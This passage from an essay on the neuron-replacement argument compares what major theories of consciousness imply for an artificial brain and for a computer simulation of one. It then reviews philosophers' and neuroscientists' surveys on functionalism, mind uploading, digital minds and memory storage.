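$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times \$100 = \$8.6 \text{ trillion}$$

and human neurons are larger and more complicated than a young fish's. The images would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for the mouse. A simulation of its brain with simple units would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which a handful of current processors could hold between them.

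Recording what neurons do may be harder than mapping them. Researchers can preserve a dead brain and take years to photograph it, but they have to measure activity while the animal is alive. By 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and the methods that covered the most neurons were usually too slow to catch single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult. They therefore propose studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, then using those rules to predict the activity of mammalian neurons from their anatomy. Artificial neurons for a human brain would probably depend on such rules too, since surgeons could not measure how each of 86 billion neurons responds to every possible input.

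## What theories of consciousness imply about a replaced brain

Suppose researchers found those rules and knew how every neuron in a patient's brain would respond to every input. Surgeons could then replace the whole brain with artificial units. Alternatively, programmers could write a program that calculates what every neuron would do, run it on an ordinary computer and connect the computer to the patient's body by radio. If both worked, the patient would behave the same way with either, but the main theories of consciousness differ on which would preserve consciousness.

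| Theory | Replaced brain | Program on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace and higher-order theories, read as functionalist | Conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Conscious, if its parts affect each other as neurons do | Not conscious as a whole |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Conscious only if the units produce the brain's field | Not conscious |
| Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory | Conscious only if the units contain the right quantum process | Not conscious |
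| Biological theories | Usually not conscious, unless the units are alive | Not conscious |

### Theories that accept both

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is broadcast to processes such as speech and memory. In the replaced brain, the units for vision send the same signals to the units for speech and memory as the neurons did, so this broadcast still happens. In the program, the numbers representing visual neurons affect the numbers for speech and memory in the same pattern. If broadcasting depends only on which processes can use which information, it happens in the program too.

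Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a further state that represents them as being in it. Joe, the patient halfway through the surgery, represents himself as seeing bright red, just as Dave does. On some versions, this representation is enough for red to look bright to him, so he can't be wrong about his experience in the way the fading qualia argument describes.

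These verdicts depend on reading the theories as functionalist. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that many theories describe how consciousness works in creatures we already take to be conscious, without specifying what would be enough for it in general. A neuroscientist could believe that human experience consists of broadcasting by living neurons and have no view about whether broadcasting in silicon would produce experience. Evidence that broadcasting goes with experience in human brains doesn't count against that belief, because all those brains are made of living neurons. The functionalist reading therefore assumes premise 4 and can't be used to support it.

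If the functionalist reading is right, though, fairly rough copies of neurons might keep the patient conscious, because a system could broadcast information without matching any neuron's spikes. The surgeons may therefore not need copies as exact as the ones in Chalmers's argument.

### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, explains consciousness in terms of how a system's physical parts affect each other. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes how the theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being unified and having definite limits, and requires any conscious physical system to have matching features. To test for unity, one works out what the system would do next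 from each of its possible states, then finds the cut between its parts that would make the least difference to how it affects itself. The difference that cut makes is the system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$. If A affects B but B never affects A, cutting off B's influence on A changes nothing, so $\varphi_s$ is zero.

In IIT, a complex is a group of units with a higher $\varphi_s$ than any group it overlaps with. According to the theory, only complexes are conscious, so two overlapping groups can't both be conscious. IIT identifies an experience with the full pattern of causes and effects inside a complex, and $\Phi$, a number calculated from that pattern, measures how much consciousness there is.

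*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory to a four-unit system and a computer that simulates it. The four units, P, Q, R and S, are each either on or off, so the system has 16 possible states. A 16-row table gives the state that follows each one. The computer has 117 units. Registers called P′, Q′, R′ and S′ hold the current state of the simulation, and other units store the table as a program.

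Suppose that P and R are on, and the table specifies that Q and R should be on next. The small system makes this change in one update, while the computer takes eight. In the computer, a component called a multiplexer combines the current state with the table to find the next state, and buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the registers change. The registers then show Q′ and R′ on, and the two systems continue through the same sequence of states indefinitely.

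The four units form a single complex with a high $\Phi$ for its size. The computer as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a $\Phi$ above 6. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks in the computer's design. A change in P acts on the other units through their own connections, whereas a change in P′ can reach Q′ only through components that all the registers share.

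Findlay and colleagues also simulated a different four-unit system, which follows a rule known as Rule 110. Its pattern of causes and effects was very different from the first system's, but the computer's pattern remained simple and changed little. If IIT is right, any small experiences the computer's parts may have depend on how engineers built it and hardly at all on what it is simulating. Marshall and colleagues argue that this would also be true of a much larger computer of the same design. IIT allows an analyst to treat a whole register or logic gate as one unit, but the computer does not match the four-unit system at that scale either.

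On Chalmers's definition, however, the computer seems to be a functional isomorph of the four-unit system. It has four parts with two states each, and if someone flips P′, the registers respond eight updates later as the original units would have responded to a change in P. IIT therefore implies that organisational invariance is false, and so is premise 4 as a general principle. Its defenders can still agree with Chalmers about the surgery. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the theory to a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's, and concludes that it would be conscious in the same sense as we are. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of IIT, attributes to Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch the view that an electronic device connected like a brain would be conscious, but a brain emulation on a conventional computer would not.

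But IIT might also imply that the replaced brain isn't conscious if the artificial neurons were the wrong kind of unit. The theory counts a group of small parts as a single unit only if the group is itself properly integrated. If each of Chalmers's digital chips were a tiny version of the 117-unit computer, it might break up into fragments and not count as a unit, even though it sent perfect signals to its neighbours. Marshall and colleagues have so far analysed only conventional designs, and they propose to study neuromorphic hardware, whose parts work in parallel as neurons do, next.

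### Sudden changes in integrated information theory

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on gradual neuron replacement to criticise IIT's rejection of functionalism. One such variation might start with a patient who already has a chip for every neuron. Engineers then let one fast processor do the work of two chips, then of four, until a single processor does everything. The patient talks about the basketball game in the same way throughout. If the first system is conscious and the last isn't, experience must fade or stop along the way.

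IIT has an answer that wasn't available to the critics who compared consciousness to a rope. Integrated information can change smoothly while the group of neurons with the most of it, called the complex, changes all at once. *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* gives the example of gradually weakening the 200 million fibres that connect the brain's hemispheres. At some point, a minimal change in the traffic between them should split one mind into two. Suppose that each hemisphere by itself scores 8. While the whole brain scores 8.1, it is the complex, and there is one experience. When its score falls to 7.9, each hemisphere becomes a separate complex with its own experience.

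This makes the cut-off much less arbitrary than Chalmers supposed, because the theory determines exactly where it falls and why. But the result is no easier to believe, because the person on either side of the split would say nearly the same things, or exactly the same things in the series with merging processors.

The best evidence for IIT comes from human brains. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and measure how complex the electrical response is. The response is complex in people who are awake and much simpler in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia. This supports the idea that consciousness goes with brain activity that is both varied and integrated, though Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that many newer theories claim to explain the same finding. The finding is little evidence about whether a simulation could be conscious, since the researchers tested only brains.

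### Whether a simulated brain is like a simulated storm

A common objection to the program is that simulating something usually doesn't produce it. As Seth puts it, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer". But a program that simulates adding really does add, and Seth accepts that simulation is enough when the thing simulated is itself a computation. The comparison with storms therefore settles the matter only if we already know that consciousness is more like rain than like addition. It doesn't help to say that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, since that assumes, as Seth replies, that a simulated person can feel things.

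Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify when a simulation has the same organisation as a brain. They require the simulation's states to be real divisions in the machine that affect what it does, and to respond to interference as the brain's states would. Describing a computer's memory as standing for neurons is not enough, because an observer can always do that.

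They illustrate this with a system that has two binary variables, $x$ and $y$, and receives an input $u$ at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

Here $\oplus$ is exclusive or, and the output is $x$. One way to build the system is with two registers that the machine overwrites at every step. Another is with a long chain of components that has a separate $x$ and $y$ for each step, so that signals only move forward. A third is with a table that stores the correct output for every possible series of inputs. All three give the same outputs until the chain ends.

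The first machine, the chain and the table respond differently to interference. In the first machine, holding the $y$ register at 0 makes $x$ equal to 0 from the next step on. In the chain, no single component plays the part of $y$ throughout. Holding the fourth $y$ at 0 fixes only the next $x$, so the experimenter would have to hold every later copy of $y$ at 0 as well to get the same effect. The table may have nothing that corresponds to $y$. Only the first machine preserves the original's internal organisation, and it could be part of an ordinary computer.

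Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, any system that shares a brain's organisation shares its consciousness. They acknowledge that the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. More usefully, they point out that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to find something in the brain's organisation that the simulation lacks.

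IIT's defenders think the wiring of the hardware provides a description of the system that isn't imposed from outside. Kanai and Ma answer that treating the hardware's components as the relevant units is also a choice imposed from outside, and that a combination of components might be a better unit. IIT assumes that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, but Kanai and Ma don't. If a system can be conscious at several levels, the coarse pattern formed by P′, Q′, R′ and S′ might support an experience regardless of what the smaller parts do.

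Kanai and Ma's own requirements may nevertheless exclude the 117-unit computer. Like Bishop's deletions, the philosopher Tim Maudlin's machine Olympia raises the question of why parts that never do anything should matter to consciousness. Kanai and Ma answer that they don't, and that what a system would have done under other conditions counts only if it depends on parts that are active now. But the computer's response to an unexpected change in P′ would come from a row of the table that it may never otherwise read. A program that calculated each neuron's next state with the same formula at every step would better meet their requirements, because it would use the same machinery whatever happened.

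The claim that idle parts don't count toward consciousness also raises a problem for biological brains. Many neurons are silent during a headache but would have fired if something else had happened, and it is unclear whether they count. According to integrated information theory, they do as long as they could have fired. The theory predicts that if a drug prevented them from firing, they would stop contributing to the experience, even though they were already silent.

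### From homunculi to marks on paper

Chalmers's own argument leads from the replaced brain to something like a program. In the first stage, homunculi replace the neurons, as in Cuda's story about Fred. The result is much like Ned Block's example in which the population of China is organised to function as a brain. Block thought it bizarre that this could produce a mind. Chalmers answers that a hundred billion neurons do produce a mind, even though that seems equally bizarre.

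In the second stage, the homunculi take over one another's jobs until one does the work of all 86 billion, keeping every neuron's state on paper. Chalmers thinks that if the causal organisation survives, the same reasoning about faded experience applies, and the system of marks on paper is conscious.

Someone who accepts the first stage can reject the second by denying that the organisation survives. In the replaced brain, one unit's signal directly changes the next unit. On paper, one mark leads to another only when the homunculus reads it, consults a rule and writes the new mark, and the same homunculus stands between every pair of components. Marshall and colleagues found a similar bottleneck in the computer. Chalmers can reply that a change in one mark still reliably leads to the right change in another, and that many causes in the brain also work through intermediate steps. But the steps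 connecting one pair of neurons usually aren't shared by every other pair.

The person who refuses still has to say what happens to experience as the homunculi merge. They could borrow Chalmers's reply to Bishop and say that the patient's beliefs fade along with the experience, because the organisation that supports those beliefs is disappearing. This works less well if the homunculi merge only in the visual system, because the patient, like the robot with clockwork vision, would still believe they had an experience that was gone. They could avoid the problem by accepting IIT's sudden changes in experience or by denying that the patient's beliefs about experience are reliable, but either option would also weaken the fading qualia argument for the replaced brain.

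Speed provides another reason to stop. If the lone homunculus needed one second to update each neuron, and the brain needed a thousand updates of every neuron per second, then one second of the patient's mental life would take

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 1{,}000 = 8.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 2.7 million years. Such a system couldn't run a living body. It would need either a simulated body or a world that slowed down to match it. Kanai and Ma say that many strange systems of this kind would fail their conditions partly because their activity isn't dense enough in time. A fast computer avoids that objection, so someone who rejects the paper because it is slow has no reason yet to reject the program.

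### Theories that require a field or a quantum process

Electromagnetic field theories, such as Johnjoe McFadden's, hold that the brain's electromagnetic field is the physical basis of conscious states. A replacement unit that sends perfect spikes but produces no field would therefore remove part of the patient's consciousness. If every unit produced the right currents in the right places, the field would be the same and the patient would still be conscious, whatever the units were made of.

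At the end of the surgery, no living neurons remain to respond to a real field. The surgeons could then turn off the field and let the units exchange numbers instead, and the patient would behave exactly as before. On a field theory, however, the patient's consciousness would end or change drastically. A field theorist who says this accepts that the final system is a functional isomorph but denies that it is conscious, so the disagreement is about premise 4. The laboratory evidence that fields affect spikes doesn't settle it, because that evidence is a reason to include the field's effects in the graph, not a reason to think that the field itself is conscious.

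A field theory also implies that the program would not be conscious. The computer has an electromagnetic field, but the field's shape depends on currents in the chips and does not usefully resemble that of the simulated brain's field.

Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff tie consciousness to quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Penrose had already argued, from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems, that human understanding involves something no computer can do. If he is right, and if this affects what people say and do, then no digital chip could reproduce a neuron's local behaviour and no program could simulate the whole brain accurately, so the isomorph could not exist. Penrose and Hameroff also claim that consciousness occurs when these quantum processes take place. On that view, an isomorph that worked without them would not be conscious.

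A replacement unit made of another material might still contain the right quantum process, in which case a quantum theory of consciousness would give no reason to reject it. Seth mentions a related proposal that quantum computers could be conscious but conventional ones couldn't. Quantum theories of consciousness have long been controversial. Seth adds that even if quantum effects contribute to human consciousness, they may only be a feature of how our brains happen to work and not be necessary for consciousness in other systems. A replacement unit could then do without them.

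### Theories that require living tissue

According to biological theories, consciousness depends on life or living tissue. This can mean that nothing lifeless could have a brain's organisation, which contradicts the existence claim, or that a lifeless system could have that organisation and feel nothing, which contradicts the conditional claim.

Searle rejects the program but takes no firm position on whether the replaced brain would be conscious, since he thinks silicon might or might not have the brain's causal powers. In his story of shrinking experience, however, he treats the conditional claim as possibly false. Godfrey-Smith's main objection, as Seth describes it, is that lifeless parts would inevitably change how the brain works and how the patient behaves, which contradicts the existence claim.

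Seth makes both kinds of objection. He cites Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) as suggesting that some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, a neuron's signals are partly a by-product of keeping itself alive. This is a good reason to think that a replacement unit must reproduce spikes that a purely electrical description wouldn't predict, but a weaker reason to think that the unit must be alive. The unit could continuously estimate how much of these compounds the neuron would have built up, and fire when the neuron would have fired.

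Seth bases a related worry on "mortal computation", which is computation that can't be separated from the material that performs it. An ordinary computer spends energy keeping its 1s and 0s exact, so that the same program gives the same result on any machine. Brains use energy so efficiently that Seth doubts they can work this way, and if they compute at all, their computations may be mortal. Like Chirimuuta's argument from energy, this argument bears more on what evolution would favour than on what surgeons could build.

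Seth's positive case starts from the idea that what we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of the signals it receives, including signals from inside the body. Predictions about the body help control it, keeping things like blood pressure within safe limits, and Seth thinks emotions are how this control feels. The surgery leaves much of this intact, because the patient still has a heart, lungs and gut, and the replaced brain still predicts their signals and regulates them to keep the patient alive.

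The surgery removes the neurons' self-maintenance. Living cells continually rebuild the materials they are made of, which biologists call autopoiesis, and silicon chips don't. Seth argues that the brain's predictions are continuous with this process, because both can be described as minimising a quantity called free energy. He admits that researchers still dispute what this similarity amounts to. Even if the similarity is real, it doesn't follow that each part of the brain has to maintain itself for the person to feel anything. Someone would need to establish that to conclude from Seth's account of emotion that the patient feels nothing.

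Seth's strongest version of the theory can be read in two ways, and he doesn't choose between them. On the first reading, the functions that matter for consciousness include metabolism by definition, as digestion includes real food, so the replaced brain would lack some of the relevant organisation and Chalmers's principle wouldn't apply to it. On the second, consciousness depends directly on what living matter is, regardless of its function, so a complete functional isomorph could be unconscious and the principle would be false. On either reading, Seth allows that living systems needn't be made of carbon, so replacing neurons with artificial ones that maintained themselves as cells do might preserve consciousness.

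Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who says biology is necessary should explain what it contributes. If another material could play metabolism's role, the difference in material doesn't matter, and if no other material could, the replaced brain won't meet their conditions. They can reasonably ask for this explanation from someone who accepts Seth's first reading. On the second reading, the contribution of living matter isn't a role, so in asking for one Kanai and Ma assume the functionalism that the theory rejects.

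Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion from idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally experiential. They argue that a program in a computer is not a conscious subject, however accurately it simulates a brain. In their account, the world is like an ocean and a conscious subject is like a whirlpool in it, which from outside looks like a living body that maintains itself. Lifeless objects are only passive ripples, so an artificial system that talks about its feelings is at best a mimic.

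Their view has less obvious consequences for the surgeons' patient, whose body is still alive after the operation. Bekkers and Ciaunica distinguish the felt qualities of experience from a more basic kind, which is the process of living and continues in dreamless sleep. The patient could still be a subject in that basic sense, since most of the body goes on maintaining itself. This leaves open whether the patient has felt qualities, such as the way red looks. Bekkers and Ciaunica answer the suggestion that a machine might have felt qualities without life by saying that we would need a different word from "consciousness" for them. But a different word wouldn't settle whether the patient has them, for example whether a headache still hurts. They also accept that evidence can't decide between their metaphysics and its rivals, and prefer theirs because they find it simpler and more coherent.

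### Hoel's substitution argument

Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that most theories of consciousness fail before anyone tests them. A theory passes a test if the experience it predicts from what is happening inside a system matches the experience researchers infer from what the system says and does.

Suppose that someone replaces the system with one that has the same inputs and outputs but works differently inside. Before the surgery, a theory on which only living neurons are conscious predicts that Dave sees red, and Dave says that he does. After the surgery, the patient says the same thing, so the researchers again infer that he sees red, but the theory predicts that he sees nothing. The same mismatch occurs in every test, and Hoel concludes that such theories are false.

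A theory can avoid this by depending only on inputs and outputs. One such theory could be that anything that reports seeing red does see red. But then its prediction can never differ from the researchers' inference, and Hoel calls such a theory trivial. Earlier critics had used a similar substitution against IIT. They replaced a network with loops by one in which signals only move forward, which has no integrated information.

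Hoel extends the dilemma to theories about computation. Any computable input-output function $f$ has a shortest program that computes it, $K(f)$. Let $N$ be any other program that computes $f$. If a theory implies that $N$ and $K(f)$ differ in consciousness, it fails when someone swaps one for the other. If it never implies a difference, the details of $N$ don't matter and the theory is trivial. A global workspace theory faces this dilemma because the shortest program may have no workspace.

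Organisational invariance seems to do better, because it implies the same answer for Dave and for the patient with the replaced brain. But if its defenders deny that Block's computer full of spreadsheets is conscious, a different substitution produces the same mismatch. Hoel's argument is therefore no reason to prefer Chalmers's principle to the theories that reject it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that researchers should draw the same conclusion from the same report, whatever has been substituted. Someone who thinks living neurons are necessary will not infer from a silicon patient's words that the patient sees red, so their theory's prediction doesn't conflict with what they infer. If the copy is perfect, the report is equally likely whether or not silicon supports experience, so it can neither refute nor confirm their theory. Hoel is right that this leaves the theory untestable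 in such cases, but it may still be true of the patient.

Hoel resolves the dilemma by linking consciousness to continual learning. A fixed table or a fixed network can imitate a system that always responds in the same way, but it would soon give different answers from a system that keeps learning. Hoel concludes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, aren't conscious, because they don't keep learning after training in the way that people do. The replaced brain meets the requirement, because its units have to change with experience as neurons do. A program that simulates those changes also meets it.

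The requirement may not exclude the substitutes it is meant to exclude. The computer in Block's example opens a new spreadsheet after every input, so its responses already depend on all its earlier inputs. With enough spreadsheets, it could match the behavior of a person who learns throughout life, without changing any entry. Hoel could answer that this isn't real learning, because nothing in the spreadsheets changes. That seems right, but it appeals to how the system works inside, which is where the substitution argument began.

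## Surveys of philosophers and scientists

Surveys give only a partial picture of how many specialists hold each view about a brain of artificial neurons. The researchers who ran them asked about related matters, such as what consciousness is, whether machines could have it and where the brain keeps its memories. None asked whether a patient would still be conscious after surgeons replaced the patient's neurons with artificial ones.

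### What philosophers take consciousness to be

The largest of these surveys is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers helped to run. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Most of those invited were permanent or tenure-track staff in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and the rest worked elsewhere but had published in English. About 1,000 respondents answered an optional question about consciousness. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view. The last column is not from the survey.

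| View of consciousness | Share | What the view implies about premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33.0% | True, at some level of detail |
| Dualism | 22.0% | Nothing by itself |
| Identity theory (experiences are brain states) | 13.3% | Usually false |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% | Nothing by itself |
| Eliminativism (consciousness does not exist) | 4.5% | There is no consciousness to preserve |
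| Other | 22.7% | Unclear |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because people could choose more than one view.

Functionalism was the most popular view, chosen by about a third of respondents. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports similar support among philosophers of mind, at 36 per cent. Philosophers who did not choose functionalism may still accept premise 4, because a dualist can accept Chalmers's view that organisation determines experience by a law of nature. Those who did choose it don't have to think that a silicon brain would be conscious, because they could agree with Cao that nobody could build one.

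The survey also included a question about Searle's Chinese room. Only 18 per cent of respondents thought the room understands Chinese, and 67 per cent thought it doesn't. Functionalism had nearly twice as much support as the view that the room understands, so many functionalists apparently don't hold that view. They could say that a rulebook for handling characters has the wrong organisation, unlike a system organised like a Chinese speaker's brain. The question was also about understanding, not felt experience.

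Another question was about vagueness, which matters to Mogensen's reply to the fading qualia argument. About 52 per cent of respondents favoured the view that vagueness comes from language, which fits the version of the reply that uses truth-value gaps. The 24 per cent who favoured epistemicism would have to rely on Mogensen's defence of sudden loss instead.

Philosophers who work on metaphysics, epistemology and related subjects were more likely than others to take part. The organisers corrected for this and for gender, which hardly changed the estimated support for functionalism. They could not correct for differences they had no data on, such as whether people with firm opinions were more willing to respond.

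### Whether a person survives an upload

The organisers also asked about mind uploading, which they described as a "brain replaced by digital emulation". Of those who answered, 54 per cent said this would be death and 27.5 per cent said it would be survival.

Survival and consciousness are different questions, so this result does not necessarily count against the replacement argument. Charles, in Yudkowsky's essay, thinks that the robots leave a conscious person who is not the original patient. He would call the operation death but still accept that somebody in the patient's body can see red. Conversely, someone who thinks that a person is a living body could say that the surgeons' patient survives, since most of the body is still alive, but no longer feels anything.

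Answers to another question suggest that many respondents were thinking about identity. When asked about a teletransporter, a machine that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter, 40 per cent said the traveller dies and 35 per cent said the traveller survives. Hardly anyone would doubt that the person who steps out is conscious, since that person has an ordinary living brain, yet many philosophers think the traveller has died.

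People also tended to answer the two questions in the same way. The correlation between choosing survival in one case and choosing it in the other was 0.65. The correlation between choosing survival in the uploading case and thinking that AI systems are or will be conscious was only 0.36. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with the other:

$$0.65^2 \approx 0.42, \qquad 0.36^2 \approx 0.13$$

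Philosophers' answers about uploading correlated much more closely with their views on teletransportation than with their views on conscious machines. Still, "death" was 14 percentage points more common as an answer for uploading than for the teletransporter. Doubts about whether an emulation would feel anything may explain some of that gap, although more people answered the teletransporter question, which the survey showed to everyone.

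The description of uploading also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual, or whether the emulation has a separate device for each neuron or is a program on an ordinary computer. Both details matter to the replacement argument. Someone who accepts integrated information theory might give different answers for the two kinds of emulation.

The philosophers also answered a more direct question about which groups have some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39 per cent said yes, 27 per cent said no, and about a third said neither. Those who said no may have thought that conscious machines are impossible, or only that nobody will build one. The philosophers answered in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and their views may have changed since.

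### What consciousness researchers think about machines

Researchers who study consciousness seem more open to the idea. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 166 people who attended the 2018 or 2019 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness and said they researched consciousness. The team advertised the survey on social media, on flyers and in talks. Most respondents were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers, and 39 per cent were graduate students. The sample included roughly 37 per cent of attendees in 2018 but only 16 per cent in 2019.

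Two thirds (67.1 per cent) thought that machines definitely or probably could have consciousness. Almost the same share (67.5 per cent) thought that a full explanation of all functional and behavioural properties would still leave something out. If the same people answered both questions, at least

$$67.1 + 67.5 - 100 = 34.6 \text{ per cent}$$

of them must have said yes to both. There is nothing inconsistent about that. Chalmers would give the same pair of answers, because he thinks that experience always accompanies the right organisation but that describing the organisation doesn't explain it. The two answers were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.12, which was not statistically significant), so doubting that function explains consciousness did not go with doubting that machines could have it.

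Francken and colleagues warn that the question about explanation may have been ambiguous. Some respondents may have taken it to be about whether inputs and outputs are enough to explain consciousness, and others about whether consciousness does anything useful. The word "machines" is also imprecise. Seth, who helped run the survey, and Searle both allowed that artificial systems could have minds, so either could say yes to the question about machines and still deny premise 4.

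Thirty-four per cent of respondents thought that zombies are possible given the actual laws of physics. This is also limited evidence about premise 4. On Chalmers's view, the law connecting organisation with experience may be an addition to the laws of physics, in which case physics alone would not rule zombies out. And someone who says that zombies are impossible may be thinking only of exact physical copies of people, which a silicon brain is not.

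We also can't infer these researchers' views on the patient from the theories they favour, because 61 per cent of them rated between three and nine theories as promising.

### How likely specialists think conscious computers are

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. They first asked how likely it is that digital minds are possible in principle. The median answer was 90 per cent, the mean was 86 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent.

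Caviola and Saad found these people through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI organisations and their own contacts, and they say that the sample probably has too many people who take digital minds seriously. This could affect the results considerably, because forecasts differed between groups in the sample. The median estimate of the chance that digital minds will exist by 2040 was 50.5 per cent among researchers on digital minds, 35 per cent among academics and 15 per cent among forecasters. However, a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which Caviola also worked on, gave a median estimate of 50 per cent for AI with subjective experience by 2050, and the 67 specialists gave the same median for digital minds by that year. This gives some support to the specialists' forecasts, but it doesn't show that a broader group would also put the chance of digital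 minds being possible at 90 per cent.

Participants could explain their answers, and one reason they gave for thinking that digital minds are possible was gradual replacement. Caviola and Saad's paraphrase of this reason is a short version of the fading qualia argument. Other reasons were that the brain seems special because of how it works, not what it is made of, and that there is no evidence that consciousness requires biology. Caviola and Saad list a reason if even one participant gave it and don't report how many gave each, so we can't tell how many people the fading qualia argument had persuaded.

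The sceptics wrote that computational functionalism is probably false, that experience might need a biological substrate, and that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule out digital minds. None of the sceptics disputed a particular step of the replacement argument in the listed replies.

Some participants relied on Chalmers's argument, so their high estimates are not independent evidence for it. If a participant raised their estimate from 60 to 90 per cent after reading Chalmers, a reader who became more confident in the argument because of that estimate would be counting the argument twice.

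Caviola and Saad also asked how likely it was that some computer system of a given kind could have subjective experience. The median answer was 88 per cent for brain simulations, 70 per cent for machine learning systems, and 85 per cent for a mixed category that included quantum computers and neuromorphic hardware. One comment was that neuromorphic systems are better candidates than brain simulations because they more clearly replicate the brain's functions, instead of arguably just simulating them. The surgeons' network of devices differs from a program on an ordinary computer in the same way. The medians do not reflect this difference, perhaps because the mixed category was so broad that some participants were unsure what it covered.

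Even the 88 per cent estimate is for a weaker claim than the one Chalmers defends. A brain simulation that felt anything would count as having subjective experience, even if it saw blue where the original brain saw red.

### Where neuroscientists think memories are

Surgeons who replaced a neuron would have to preserve whatever it contributes to the patient's memories, so a graph of the brain has to record that contribution too. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists about what that contribution is. The researchers offered to pay people for completing the survey. They emailed people who had published on the physical basis of memory, of whom 33 (12 per cent) replied, and people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, of whom 279 (7 per cent) replied. These response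 rates are low, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on brain emulation had no special reason to reply.

Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than molecular details. If the minority is right, much of what the patient remembers is stored inside the neurons, and each artificial neuron would have to start with an internal state that matched the molecules of the neuron it replaced.

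Fewer people (45.6 per cent) agreed that someone could in theory read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of the brain's structure, even one that included its biomolecules. Another 32.1 per cent disagreed. At least a quarter of the respondents therefore seem to think that memories are mainly in the connections but did not agree that someone could read them from such a snapshot. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else someone might need to read a memory, the most common choices were recordings of changing brain activity (46.5 per cent) and information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43 per cent).

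The surgeons have an easier task in one respect, because they don't need to read the memories. They could copy the structures that store memories without being able to interpret them, as long as they knew which structures mattered. But the neuroscientists did not agree on which ones do. Most thought that someone reading memories could ignore the arrangement of atoms within molecules but would need structures about 500 nanometres across. There was no consensus about the scales in between, which include the types and positions of individual molecules.

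The questions about emulation come closest to the replacement argument. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it is that a whole brain emulation, which by their definition behaves indistinguishably from the original, could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 per cent for an emulation based on a map of the animal's brain and recordings from other members of its species, and 62 per cent if the recordings came from the same animal. This is consistent with the fly simulations, whose wiring diagram left out numbers that affected the network's behaviour.

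These estimates are about premises 1 to 3, since they concern what a copy would do, not what it would feel. They are much lower than the 88 per cent that Caviola and Saad's participants gave for conscious brain simulations, but the two figures don't conflict. The neuroscientists judged whether particular kinds of data would be enough to copy a particular animal, while Caviola and Saad's participants could imagine any brain simulation, including one built from far better data. The surgeons need to copy one particular patient, so the neuroscientists' question is closer to their problem.
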